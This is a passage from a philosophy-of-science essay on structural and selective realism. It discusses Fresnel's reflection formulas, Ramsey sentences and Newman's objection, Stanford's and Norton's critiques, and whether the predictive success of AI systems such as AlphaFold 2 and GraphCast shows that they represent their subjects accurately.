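Keith Hutchison's chapter in the same book, *No Miracle after All*, returns to caloric. In 1849 James Thomson predicted that each extra atmosphere of pressure lowers the freezing point of water by about 0.0075°C, and his brother William, later Lord Kelvin, soon confirmed this by experiment. James imagined an engine that ran on freezing water, and he assumed that it gave out as much heat as it took in, as it would if heat were an indestructible fluid. An engine actually turns some of its heat into work, but across a temperature difference of 0.0075°C it can convert at most about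 one part in 36,000, so his false assumption was very nearly true of the engine he used.

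## Structural realism

Physicists kept Laplace's formula for the speed of sound after they abandoned caloric, and Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen after they abandoned his orbits. Structural realists think physicists usually keep a successful theory's equations and replace its account of what the equations describe, and they conclude that success supports only the equations. Worrall took this view from Poincaré. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poincaré thought that discarded theories captured the true relations between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes".

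If this is right, realists have much less work to do, because they can separate the equations from their original interpretation instead of checking each derivation to see which claims it used.

### Fresnel's reflection formulas

Worrall's main example is Fresnel's theory of reflection. When light strikes a sheet of glass, part of it bounces off and the rest enters the glass and bends. Call the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface i, and the corresponding angle inside the glass r. The plane that contains both rays is the plane of incidence. In the early 1820s Fresnel worked out the size of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one. Ignoring signs, his results were

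sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) for light vibrating perpendicular to the plane of incidence

tan(i − r)/tan(i + r) for light vibrating within that plane

Squaring each fraction gives the share of that component that the glass reflects. Suppose light strikes glass at 45°, and the glass has a refractive index of 1.5. Then sin r is sin 45° divided by 1.5, or 0.471, so r is 28.1°. The first fraction is sin 16.9° divided by sin 73.1°, which is 0.303, and its square is 0.092. The glass therefore reflects about 9 per cent of the light that vibrates perpendicular to the plane. The second fraction is 0.092, so the glass reflects less than 1 per cent of the other component. Polarising sunglasses reduce glare because they block the component that reflects more strongly.

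Fresnel thought that light was a sideways vibration in an elastic ether, which was denser in glass than in air. He assumed that the ether's movement along the surface is the same just above the glass as just below it, and that the reflected and transmitted waves together carry as much energy as the incoming wave. For light vibrating perpendicular to the plane, let the incoming wave have size 1, the reflected wave R and the transmitted wave T. The two assumptions then become

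1 + R = T

(1 − R²) sin r cos i = T² sin i cos r

The angles appear in the second equation because they determine the wave's speed in each material and the width of the beam. Solving the two equations gives R = −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r), where the minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down.

In Maxwell's theory, light is a vibration of electric and magnetic fields. The part of the electric field that runs along the surface is the same on both sides, and the waves again conserve energy. If we let 1, R and T stand for the strengths of the electric field instead of movements of the ether, we get the same two equations and the same result. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure, and that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content".

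Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, argues that philosophers since the 1980s have badly distorted the history of this example by suggesting that Maxwell or his followers replaced the ether with a field that could exist on its own. Maxwell believed in a luminiferous ether, and his followers did not give it up before Einstein's papers of 1905. The change from Fresnel to Maxwell therefore replaced one kind of ether with another.

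This doesn't undermine Worrall's example, because physicists also kept the formulas after Einstein. But Wright examines them in modern optics and finds that they hold only in particular circumstances. A very intense laser beam, for instance, can change the refractive index of the glass it passes through. A structural realist who believes Fresnel's equations has to specify the conditions under which they are true, and Fresnel could not have known them all.

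### Ramsey sentences

Worrall's 1989 article didn't define structure. He later adopted Frank Ramsey's method, which removes a theory's words for unobservable things but keeps the relations the theory describes among them.

Suppose a doctor investigating an outbreak proposes that everyone who drank from a certain well caught a germ, and that everyone who caught the germ got a fever. Anyone can observe who drank and who has a fever, but nobody can observe the germ. To form the theory's Ramsey sentence, we replace the germ with a variable:

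There is some property X such that everyone who drank from the well has X, and everyone who has X got a fever.

The new sentence still implies that everyone who drank got a fever, but it doesn't mention germs. If the well turns out to have contained a poison, the doctor's theory was false but its Ramsey sentence was true. That looks like just what a structural realist needs for Fresnel, who was wrong about what vibrates.

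The mathematician Max Newman had found the flaw in this approach in 1928, in reply to a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell. Standard logic treats a property as just the set of things that have it. Suppose everyone who drank from the well got a fever, and let X be the set of people who drank. Everyone who drank is in X, and everyone in X got a fever, so the Ramsey sentence is true, even if the fevers had nothing to do with the well. Believing it therefore adds nothing to believing that everyone who drank got a fever.

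The same argument works for theories about unobservable things and the relations between them:

1. Suppose that a theory about particles fits all the observable facts. We can then describe an imaginary world in which the theory is true and everything observable is as it is in ours.
2. Suppose that the imaginary world contains a thousand particles, and that ours contains a thousand unobservable things of any kind. Pair them off, one to one.
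3. Whenever one particle attracts another in the imaginary world, write down the corresponding pair of real things. Make a similar list for each of the theory's other relations.
4. In standard logic a relation is just such a list. So our world contains relations with exactly the structure that the theory requires.

The argument does not depend on what the thousand things are or how they behave. In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman stated the result as a theorem. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory is right about everything observable and the world contains the right number of things.

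This is a serious problem for a realist, because structure was supposed to explain why a theory's predictions come true. It can't do that if believing in the structure amounts to believing the predictions and a claim about how many things there are.

### Replies to Newman

Worrall and his colleague Elie Zahar accept most of this. They say that a Ramsey sentence still has a great deal of content, because it sums up everything a theory implies about past, present and future observations. Ruyant (2018), in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*, objects that van Fraassen believes this too. Van Fraassen offers constructive empiricism as an alternative to realism. On his view, accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things.

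A more ambitious reply keeps some of the theory's vocabulary. An atom is smaller than a molecule in the same sense that a cat is smaller than a dog, so there is no need to replace "smaller than" with a variable. This rules out some of the arbitrary lists in Newman's argument. But it doesn't help with terms like "charge", which in the first instance apply only to unobservable things, and most of the interesting claims in physics involve such terms.

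Other structural realists restrict which properties and relations count. Joseph Melia and Saatsi considered requiring them to be natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. "Being either the moon or a left shoe" is a property in the logician's sense, but not a natural one. The restriction blocks Newman's argument, but the pessimistic induction then applies again. Chemists once thought that containing phlogiston was a natural property. If a structural realist claims that some natural property has the role that phlogiston had in an old theory, Laudan's cases count against that kind of claim.

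Melia and Saatsi preferred to restrict the claim to modal relations, which concern what would happen as well as what does. The doctor would then claim that anyone who drank from the well would acquire X, and that anyone with X would get a fever. A list of the people who actually drank can't make this true, because the claim also covers people who might have drunk but didn't.

Ruyant replies that we can make a longer list. For every physically possible situation, let X include whoever drinks from the well in that situation. Newman's argument then still works, and the modal Ramsey sentence is true if the theory's predictions would be correct in every possible situation and there are enough things. Ruyant calls this position modal empiricism and thinks it may be the best one available. It goes beyond van Fraassen's view because it covers experiments that nobody will ever perform. But modal empiricism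 extends the theory's success to more cases without explaining that success. If everyone who drank from the well would get a fever, we still want to know why, and "there is a germ in the water" is the right kind of answer.

Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, avoids Newman's objection by denying that structure is purely formal. A house and its blueprint have the same abstract structure, although one is made of brick and the other of ink. Two things share a concrete structure only if the same relations hold between the same kinds of properties. Chakravartty argues that realists can know concrete structures, which he identifies with relations between causal properties such as mass, charge and volume. For example, heating a gas at fixed volume raises its pressure. Because a claim about concrete structure specifies the properties involved, arbitrarily chosen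 relations cannot satisfy it.

The drawback is that we now claim to know something about what things are like in themselves. David Papineau complained that restricting belief to structure is then "no restriction at all". Chakravartty thinks this gets things backwards, because the more careful realists had already stopped believing everything in a theory and had moved towards structuralism without saying so. That may be true of them, but it means that a realist can no longer tell from the word "structure" which claims to leave out.

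### Structure and nature

Psillos had already argued that nobody can draw the line Worrall needs between structure and nature. In Newton's theory, a body with twice the mass needs twice the force to give it the same acceleration. This is a relation between quantities, so it belongs to the theory's structure. We also learn from it what mass is, namely a body's resistance to acceleration. Psillos pointed out that when scientists describe the nature of something, they normally list its properties and relations and give equations for its behaviour. If we know all of that about mass, it is hard to say what further nature we are missing.

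Chakravartty agrees that we can't know the structure of things without learning something about their nature, but holds that the two are different. A thing keeps its properties when it isn't interacting with anything, as a match is flammable while still in the box, but the relations between things exist only when they interact.

Psillos seems right about mass, but his argument is weaker for the ether. Fresnel's claim that light vibrates in an elastic medium goes well beyond his equations, and physicists could reject it while keeping the equations. The distinction between structure and nature is therefore one of degree, and structural realists draw the boundary in different places. In *Structural Realism Continuity and its Limits*, Votsis allows structure to include some information about intrinsic properties, which are those a thing has independently of anything else. James Ladyman denies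 that there are any intrinsic properties.

Ladyman's denial belongs to ontic structural realism, a more radical version of the view, which holds that structure is all there is. In 1998 he distinguished it from epistemic structural realism, which holds that structure is all we can know. He argued that the epistemic version doesn't improve much on ordinary realism when theories change. A Ramsey sentence avoids naming the things the theory described, but still commits us to them.

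Much of the support for the ontic version comes from quantum mechanics. Two electrons in the lowest energy level of an atom have the same mass, charge and distribution in space. Their spins are opposite, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own. So the electrons stand in a relation that no difference between them could account for. Ontic structural realists conclude that physicists should stop treating particles as individuals that exist before they enter into relations.

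The usual objection is that a relation needs things to relate. One answer is that whenever physicists look more closely, the things turn out to consist of further relations. Michael Esfeld takes a more moderate view, that the things exist but have no properties beyond their relations to one another. Van Fraassen objects instead that if there is nothing but structure, a physical structure no longer differs from a mathematical one.

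Even if the ontic view is right about electrons, it gives little help with caloric or the ether. Someone who believes that the world consists of relations still has to find out which of a theory's claims about those relations its success supports. Ladyman suggests trusting the theory's modal claims. Newton explained why the same side of the moon always faces the earth by showing how the earth's gravity would slow the moon's spin until it matched the moon's orbit. General relativity replaced his account of gravity but kept that explanation, along with its implications for what would happen to other moons. This is a good example of an explanation that survived, but ordinary selective realists can claim it too, because it depends on how gravity varies with distance, not on what gravity is.

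### What Fresnel's derivation used

Saatsi accepts neither Worrall's account of Fresnel's success nor Psillos's. Worrall had also written that Fresnel was right that optical effects depend on "the oscillations of something or other at right angles to the light". Saatsi points out that this claim attributes a physical property to light, one that an ether and an electromagnetic field can both have, and so is not about mathematical form. Fresnel's success therefore doesn't imply that only his mathematics deserves belief.

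The derivation supports Saatsi. It used three general claims: something vibrates at right angles to the light's path, its movement or strength along the surface is the same on both sides, and the waves conserve energy. All three hold in Maxwell's theory, and none requires an elastic solid. Saatsi considers Psillos's argument that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field irrelevant, because the derivation works whether or not it did.

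Taking the elastic ether seriously would have hindered Fresnel. When two solids are joined, their movement has to match in every direction, or gaps would open between them. Fresnel matched only the movement along the surface. Light vibrating within the plane of incidence also involves movement into and out of the glass, and Fresnel's second formula, which covers this case, makes that movement jump at the boundary. When George Green properly calculated the reflection from an elastic solid in the 1830s, he got a different formula. In Maxwell's theory the corresponding part of the electric field does jump at the boundary, so Fresnel was right not to match it, for a reason he didn't know.

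Busch (2008), in *Eclectic realism*, objects that such general properties do nothing by themselves. An electric field pushes the charges in a piece of glass, not the property of "vibrating at right angles", so Busch asks what the general property is supposed to explain. Saatsi separates two explanatory tasks. To explain why glass reflects 9 per cent of the light, a physicist needs the electric field and the charges. To explain why Fresnel's calculation gave 9 per cent, we need only show that the claims he used were true, and they can be true without mentioning a field. This distinction answers most of Busch's objection.

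### How far to weaken a claim

Saatsi's three claims are weaker versions of what Fresnel believed, and we could go on weakening them:

1. The particles of an elastic ether vibrate at right angles to the light.
2. Something vibrates at right angles to the light, and its movement or strength along a surface is the same on both sides.
3. There is some quantity that satisfies Fresnel's equations.
4. The light that we measure follows Fresnel's formulas.

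Vickers's test denies support to a claim when a weaker one would have been enough, so it moves us from the first claim to the second. A structural realist who relies on Ramsey sentences goes on to the third. But Newman's argument shows that the third claim adds almost nothing to the fourth, so the third is not a stable position.

Van Fraassen is content with the fourth. In his own version of structuralism, science accumulates knowledge of the structure of observable phenomena. This fits a simple explanation of why equations survive. Physicists won't accept a new theory unless it reproduces the successes of the old one, so Fresnel's formulas would have survived as long as they matched the measurements, whatever light is. Stemeroff (2022) therefore warns that the survival of structure must show that both theories in some sense represent the same reality. Otherwise critics can dismiss it as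 a useful habit of scientists.

Van Fraassen acknowledges a difficulty with the empiricist version. A mathematician can show that one abstract structure fits inside another, but a beam of light isn't an abstract structure. In *Representation*, van Fraassen (2006) asks what it means to say that a physical thing fits an abstract structure, and argues that his own view and structural realism share the problem.

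The best reason to stop at the second claim is that it explains the fourth. If something vibrates in that way and the waves conserve energy, the glass has to reflect 9 per cent. The third claim explains nothing that the fourth doesn't already contain. A realist should therefore stop weakening a claim when the next step would lose the explanation, which here happens well before only the equations remain.

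Structural realism could still be useful as a separate position, because it sorts claims by kind. Scientists could then apply it to a present theory without waiting for a successor to reveal which claims had mattered. Stanford objects that selective realists depend on this kind of hindsight. The title of Ladyman's chapter *Structure not Selection* (2021) presents the two approaches as alternatives.

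But equations are not a reliable guide to what a theory got right. Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen, for instance, survived in Dirac's theory partly by luck. Stanford gives the example of Francis Galton, who held that a child inherits half its characteristics from its parents, a quarter from its grandparents, and so on. Genetics kept at most a statistical pattern from this law. Galton thought grandparents made a separate contribution, but in Mendel's theory they affect a child only through the genes its parents pass on.

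Relations can also survive a change of theory when they aren't expressed as equations. Supporters of the phlogiston theory recognised that burning, breathing and the rusting of metals are the same kind of process, and that smelting an ore reverses it. Chemists still believe this, although they describe the process as combining with oxygen instead of losing phlogiston.

Lyons (2016), in *Structural realism versus deployment realism*, argues that the history of astronomy leaves structural realists with a dilemma. In 1784 the English clergyman John Michell reasoned that gravity slows particles of light as they leave a star, and that none could escape from a sufficiently massive one. In 1796 Laplace made the same prediction. Setting the speed needed to escape equal to the speed of light, c, gives the largest radius that a dark star of mass M can have:

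R = 2GM/c²

where G is the constant in Newton's law of gravitation. General relativity gives exactly this radius for a black hole, which is about 3 kilometres for one with the mass of the sun. Yet in general relativity gravity doesn't slow light down in this way and isn't a force that acts instantly at a distance. If "structure" includes relations like these, Michell and Laplace got it wrong and succeeded anyway. If structural realists loosen the word until both theories share a structure, then to say that a theory has the right structure is to say very little.

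The formula is less of a coincidence than it looks. The only lengths that can be made from G, M and c are multiples of GM/c². Any theory on which a large enough mass traps light, at a length that depends only on these three quantities, will therefore give some multiple of GM/c², so only the factor of 2 was luck. Michell and Laplace were right that gravity affects light and can trap it. But this defence picks out the true claims behind the prediction, as selective realists do, and doesn't rely on a general trust in structure.

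*Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* defends a more modest version of structural realism. In this version, structure often survives a change of theory but needn't always, and we can also know about the things that stand in the relations. This fits the historical cases better, but we still have to decide in each case whether to trust the structure.

Ramsey sentences don't remove the need for that decision either. The Ramsey sentence of a whole theory replaces its theoretical terms with variables but keeps all its claims, including the idle ones, and a single false prediction makes it false. Newton's theory gives the wrong orbit for Mercury, so its Ramsey sentence is false and can't explain why the theory correctly predicted Neptune. Lyons adds that our best present theories have the same problem. Together, general relativity and quantum field theory give a value for the energy of empty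 space that is wrong by a factor of up to 10¹²⁰. To get a Ramsey sentence that could be true, a structural realist would first have to select among the theory's claims, leaving out those responsible for such failures.

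## Whether the working claims can be identified in advance

Selective realists have mostly identified working posits in theories that scientists had already replaced, when it was clear which claims had survived. Stanford objected in 2003, and again in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, that this makes their view too easy to defend. If a realist defines the working posits of the wave theory of light as the claims physicists still accept, those posits are bound to be true by present standards, whether or not they produced the theory's successes.

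This method also gives no guidance about present theories, because nobody knows which of their claims will survive. Stanford therefore asks for "prospectively applicable" criteria, which scientists could have applied to a past theory while they still believed it and can apply to current theories. In *No Refuge for Realism* (2002), he argued that nobody had supplied any. In his view, Kitcher's criterion makes every theoretical posit idle, and the histories of the ether and caloric refute Psillos's.

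The charge of circularity doesn't apply to every selective realist. Some check which claims a derivation used, rather than which claims survived, and this check can give a result unfavourable to realism. For example, no true part of Laplace's assumptions would have given his 1816 figure for the speed of sound, so a realist has to attribute that success to luck. But philosophers have usually done this checking with hindsight, when they already knew which claims to suspect.

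### What scientists thought essential

Psillos left it to scientists to judge which of their posits were responsible for a theory's success, and Saatsi agreed. Stanford replies that leading scientists have judged badly. James Clerk Maxwell ended his 1873 treatise on electricity by arguing that because energy takes time to pass between bodies, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists" on the way. Physicists now think that the electromagnetic field carries the energy without any material medium. August Weismann argued in 1892 that different kinds of body cell must receive different hereditary material, and called this conclusion "inevitable". But nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes and differ in which ones are active. Neither man had thought of the alternative that later scientists adopted, so each took a false claim to be essential.

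Stanford draws a new pessimistic induction from such cases. He argues that scientists have been unreliable judges of what their theories' successes required, so we shouldn't trust our own judgement about present theories. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses him of cherry-picking cases against realism. A handful of cases can't establish a rate of error, and there are cases on the other side, such as Newton declining to say in his *Principia* what causes gravity. But Maxwell and Weismann were experts judging the central claims of their own subjects, so a realist who relies on such judgements needs evidence that they are usually right.

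Physicists today would give several answers if asked which claims of quantum mechanics the success of flash memory supports. Flash memory depends on tunnelling, in which electrons pass through an insulating layer that, according to older physics, they lack the energy to cross. Physicists predict how many get through by calculating a quantity called the wave function, but they disagree about what it describes. Some think it collapses when someone makes a measurement. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation think it never collapses and the world splits into branches with different results. Followers of David Bohm think it guides particles that always have definite positions.

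### Starting from the equations

In *The Prospective Stance in Realism*, Votsis (2011) defends realism but agrees that realists were wrong to rely on scientists' opinions. He also thinks they reasoned backwards by treating a claim's survival in later theories as the main sign of its truth. Whether a prediction needs a claim is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on when anyone notices. Fresnel's calculations didn't need the mechanical ether, even if nobody realised this until much later. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain how to identify unneeded claims sooner.

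To identify the working claims in advance, Votsis proposes believing a theory's equations, with only as much interpretation as they need to yield confirmed predictions. In quantum mechanics, he would keep the Schrödinger equation, which governs how the wave function changes, and the practical rules that connect its terms with measurements. He would drop collapse, many worlds and Bohm's particles, because no experiment has confirmed a prediction that distinguishes them. He predicts that any more successful theory will contain the Schrödinger equation, at least as a limiting case.

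That forecast is probably right, but it is weak support for realism. Van Fraassen could make the same forecast, since a successor will have to predict tunnelling at least as well as quantum mechanics does. Votsis answers that equations can't predict anything without some unobservable content. Fresnel's equations, for example, contain refractive indices, which depend on the speed of light in glass, and nobody can detect that speed with unaided senses. This answer works well for refractive indices but less well for the wave function, because the practical rules connect the wave function only with the probabilities of measurement results. Votsis himself calls it a "monumental" task to work out how much interpretation quantum mechanics needs.

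### Working backwards from the prediction

Vickers suggested a more general recipe in 2013:

1. Choose an impressive novel prediction whose derivation is fairly uncontroversial.
2. Work backwards from the prediction, one step at a time.
3. At the last step of the derivation, keep only the content of the assumptions that is absolutely necessary for the prediction.
4. At the step before, keep only the content necessary to derive what you have just kept, and continue in this way.

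We can try this on tunnelling. Inside the insulator, the Schrödinger equation implies that the wave function shrinks with depth x in proportion to e^(−κx), where

κ = √(2m(V − E))/ħ

Here m is the electron's mass, V − E is the energy it lacks, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The probability of finding the electron at a given place is proportional to the square of the wave function's size there, so the fraction of electrons that cross a layer of thickness L falls roughly as e^(−2κL). If V − E is 1 electronvolt, κ is 5.12 per nanometre, and each extra nanometre of insulator cuts the fraction by a factor of about 28,000.

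The second-to-last step needs the Schrödinger equation and the size of the energy gap. The last step needs only the rule that turns the wave function into a probability, not collapse, other worlds or definite positions. Supporters of each interpretation accept that rule. By this recipe, then, tunnelling clearly gives no reason to prefer one interpretation to another.

It gives no clear answer about the wave function, because of two gaps Vickers acknowledges. One is that "as if P" can always replace P. Vickers's reply, that "as if" adds nothing, seems reasonable for an overloaded lift. But some physicists seriously believe the wave function is only a device for calculating probabilities, and a realist can't dismiss their view as a verbal trick.

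"Absolutely necessary" content also has no agreed meaning. It could be a Ramsey sentence, a minimally interpreted equation or a fuller claim that explains the result. For Fresnel's theory of light, a realist could believe only that something vibrates at right angles to the light's path. It is harder to say what that "something" would be in quantum mechanics, because the wave function of two electrons varies over a space with six dimensions rather than three.

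Vickers has the more modest aim of identifying some claims that a success doesn't support, which even an incomplete recipe can do. He thinks Bohr could have done this in 1913. Bohr may have found it inconceivable that an electron could have a fixed energy without a fixed orbit, but he could still have noticed that his prediction about helium used only the energies, and that his belief in the orbits rested on a further inference from those energies.

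This also helps with Stanford's examples, because scientists can be poor judges of what must be true and still check what a derivation used. Maxwell could have noticed that his equations for electromagnetic waves don't specify what the medium is made of, even if he couldn't imagine waves without one. Weismann correctly predicted that sex cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material, since otherwise the amount would double in every generation. That argument doesn't rely on any claim about how the material is distributed among body cells.

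However, Vickers also suggests that the claims we identify in this way will disappear from later science. That doesn't follow, because a claim can lack support from one success and still be true. Some nineteenth-century chemists calculated the proportions in which elements combine without believing that atoms were real, yet atoms remained part of later chemistry.

### Claims in long use

Badino (2016), in *How To Make Selective Realism More Selective (and More Realist Too)*, argues that Stanford demands too much. He thinks waiting for the next theory isn't enough to identify the essential claims, since a claim that survives one change of theory may not survive another. He also thinks waiting is unnecessary, because scientists test a claim by using it in many calculations over many years. He would believe a claim if it is built into reliable methods of calculation that have led to important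 successes.

His example is Newton's law of gravitation. The moon's orbit slowly turns, and Newton could explain only half the observed rate. Leonhard Euler considered whether a thin medium might be resisting the motion of the planets and the moon, but the equations became unmanageable. In 1749 Alexis Clairaut found the missing half by carrying the usual approximation one step further. His method still produced some terms that grew without limit over time, which he removed with ad hoc assumptions. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and Laplace then spent years making such methods more reliable. By 1787 Laplace had used them to explain long-standing irregularities in the motions of Jupiter, Saturn and the moon.

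Badino is right that astronomers then had good reason to believe the law without waiting for Einstein. Long and varied use makes it unlikely that a success came from two errors cancelling out, as Laplace's first figure for the speed of sound did. But the same calculations treated gravity as acting instantly at any distance, which is false according to general relativity, and long use made that assumption look as secure as the rest of the law. Long use also doesn't settle whether the wave function is real. Physicists have used the Schrödinger equation successfully for a century, but those who think the wave function is real do the same calculations as those who think it is a calculating device.

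### Defence and guidance

Vickers thinks philosophers have confused two projects, defending realism against historical cases and telling people what to believe. Harker, for example, held that an answer to Laudan requires criteria for identifying the claims that deserve belief. Vickers replies that the burden is on the critic, who has to find an impressive success, reconstruct its derivation, and show that the derivation used a claim that deserved belief but was not even approximately true. The realist only has to show that one of these steps fails.

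Hindsight is legitimate in the first project, because critics usually rely on present physics when they call the ether false, and realists may do the same when they look for something true in Fresnel's reasoning. Stanford's demand for criteria that work in advance is an objection to the second project. But the second project matters more to most realists, who wanted to justify trust in current science. Even if they can explain why theories of caloric and the ether succeeded, they still need a way to decide what to believe about the wave function.

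In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2023), Vickers proposed trusting a claim if at least 95 per cent of a large and diverse scientific community regards it as established fact. That share of physicists would surely agree that electrons tunnel, but no interpretation of quantum mechanics would come close to that level of agreement. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, objects that wide agreement is a sign of good evidence but doesn't make the evidence good. Following the rule in 1880 might also have meant believing in the ether.

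### Whether selection adds anything

Norton has a broader complaint about selective realism. He holds that experience can support a scientific claim very strongly but never make it certain, and that we have no other way to learn such truths about the world. Selective realists go beyond what induction allows if they promise that their chosen claims will last or ignore good evidence for the others. Otherwise, they add nothing in principle to the advice to believe claims as far as the evidence supports them.

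J. J. Thomson had good evidence in 1897 that cathode rays were streams of charged particles, later called electrons. Norton and Jonathan Bain found that the most stable part of later theories of the electron was its Hamiltonian or Lagrangian, mathematical expressions from which physicists derive how the electron behaves. Thomson couldn't have known that this part would last. Norton argues that Thomson would have been irrational to ignore his evidence just because later physicists would revise the claim that electrons are particles.

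Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines (1824) shows how hard it can be to identify the essential claims, even in hindsight. Psillos held that Carnot didn't need his false assumption that heat is conserved. Norton replies that this assumption was Carnot's reason for thinking that an engine must pass heat from a hot body to a cold one. An engine working between 100°C and 0°C can convert at most 27 per cent of the heat it takes in, but someone who knew only that heat can turn into work would naturally guess that all of it could.

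Norton seems right that Carnot used the false assumption. A selective realist can reply that Carnot needed only the weaker claim that no engine can keep turning heat into work without giving some of the heat to a colder body. That claim is true, but physicists did not state it as a separate law until the 1850s.

Another of Norton's examples is more favourable to selective realism. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered that the stars seem to shift slightly during the year, and explained this by combining the earth's velocity with that of light. He used Newton's rule for adding velocities, which gives the wrong speed for the light but almost exactly the right direction. Norton notes that Bradley could plausibly have credited the whole rule with his success. But the shift depends only on the direction, so even then, someone applying Vickers's recipe would have found that Bradley's success did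 not support what the rule implies about speed.

Norton's dilemma is a serious problem for realists who promise that the claims they identify will be permanent. It is less serious for those who accept that they are only applying ordinary induction, because people often apply induction badly and guidance can still help them. The realists Laudan criticised let a theory's success support every claim in it, and checking which claims were used to derive the success is a way to avoid that mistake.

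Norton gives a present-day example in which the two approaches agree. When a kilogram of water boils at 100°C, its entropy rises by about 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin. Engineers get this figure by dividing the heat supplied, 2,257 kilojoules, by the absolute temperature, 373 kelvin. Norton considers the figure as well supported as anything in thermodynamics, although scientists still disagree about whether entropy is a physical quantity like energy, a measure of probability or a measure of information. Vickers's recipe leads to the same conclusion, because the calculation uses only the heat and the temperature and doesn't require deciding what entropy is.

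## What an AI system's success could be evidence for

Engineers can see the whole calculation behind the entropy of boiling water, so they can check which claims it depends on. With an AI system, people usually see only the answer and any accompanying text. A correct answer might be evidence that something inside the system represents the subject accurately, that its written reasoning is true, or that its other assertions are true. Any of these could hold without the others. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins writes no reasoning, and a language model can write a sound argument that played no part in how it reached its answer.

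### A no-miracles argument for AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. Boge (2024) notes in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions matched the measured shapes to within experimental accuracy.

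The program starts by comparing the sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions have tended to change together during evolution, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein. The program uses clues like this to form a first guess at the structure, then refines it repeatedly. Its designers know this overall plan, but nobody can translate the numbers it learned in training into rules for getting from a sequence to a shape.

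The philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argued in 2024 that the no-miracles argument applies to such systems:

1. If a system accurately represents what it makes predictions about, it will probably succeed.
2. If it doesn't, it will probably fail.
3. So a successful system probably represents its subject accurately.

The conclusion also requires a prior probability that such systems are accurate, which would be estimated from how often the systems succeed. The claim is only that this argument is as good as the original one about theories, so someone who finds the conclusion about AI absurd could use it against realism.

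Rowbottom and his colleagues write "accurately represents" rather than "is approximately true" because a neural network contains no sentences that could be true or false. A map isn't true or false either, but it can show the length of the Nile correctly or incorrectly. Some philosophers object that nothing represents anything unless someone intends it to. Rowbottom and his colleagues reply that nobody intends brain states to represent things, but most theories in the philosophy of mind hold that they do, because of their causes, organisation or function. The same could be true of the states of AlphaFold 2.

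AlphaFold 2's developers trained it by adjusting it until it fitted thousands of known structures. That training doesn't explain why this particular program works, and Musgrave made a similar point about theories. An identical program that arose by chance would predict just as well.

The argument is weaker as a guide to which parts of a system deserve credit. Rowbottom and his colleagues point out that Le Verrier needed much more than Newton's law to find Neptune, including estimates of the planets' masses, the treatment of planets as points, mathematical approximations and the Titius–Bode rule. They conclude that a success supports the accuracy of all of these taken together. That is close to the realism Laudan attacked. A neural network may contain parts that are as wrong as the Titius–Bode rule, or parts that contribute nothing to its success.

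They remark that others could build versions of the argument for selective realism, such as one that supports belief only in structure, but they don't argue for one themselves. Giovanni Galli attempts something similar in a chapter of *Artificial Minds, Realism and Evidence in Science*. On Galli's view, a climate model's success justifies belief in the processes that the model captures and predicts, but not in the rest of the theory behind it. AlphaFold's success likewise justifies belief in the predicted structures and their molecular parts. But a structure is the program's output, and once experimenters have confirmed it, nobody needs an argument from success to believe in it. A selective realist wants to know which claims behind the prediction to believe, and the program's opacity hides those claims.

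### Success without an accurate model

The second premise, that an inaccurate system will probably fail, depends on how people test the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes three ways a network could predict accurately. It might have identified a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, all three can produce the same score.

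Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, illustrate the problem with a network they trained on microscope images from one Dutch hospital to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They tested it on other slides from that hospital and on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. Given a randomly chosen cancerous image and a randomly chosen healthy one, the network scored the cancerous one higher 98 per cent of the time at the first hospital and 94 per cent at the second.

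None of the test images had been in the training data, but Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training still selected the network for its answers on images with the same patterns. They therefore suggest that most correct outputs of such systems are closer to fitting known facts than to making novel predictions.

This seems right about the first hospital, where the network could have relied partly on local staining habits. The result from the second hospital is better evidence, because a network that had learned only the first hospital's stains would have done badly there. It still doesn't show that the network recognises cancer by the features that pathologists use.

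### Quasi-representations

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel have since made a more cautious argument. In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), they claim only that success is evidence for hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. Their example is GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on past weather records. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), GraphCast beat the best conventional forecasting system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures in 2023 and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

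Suppose that some numbers inside GraphCast rise and fall with the strength of the jet stream, and that its forecasts depend on them. That match would help explain why the forecasts are right, even if philosophers disagreed about whether the numbers are *about* the jet stream. A realist could also conclude that GraphCast has learned something true about the atmosphere, while an anti-realist could accept the match without drawing that conclusion.

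The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it may be trivial. If a quasi-representation is just whatever inside GraphCast makes its forecasts correct, then every successful forecaster has one. The paper defends its argument against this charge. The jet stream version of the claim isn't trivial, because researchers could look for such numbers and fail to find them. But GraphCast's success alone doesn't show that it tracks the jet stream rather than some other pattern.

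GraphCast reproduces smaller weather systems poorly, and its forecasts are less physically consistent than those of conventional models, so its success isn't evidence that it is accurate about everything. A selective realist would therefore limit any credit to whatever produces the large-scale forecasts.

### Whether networks represent anything

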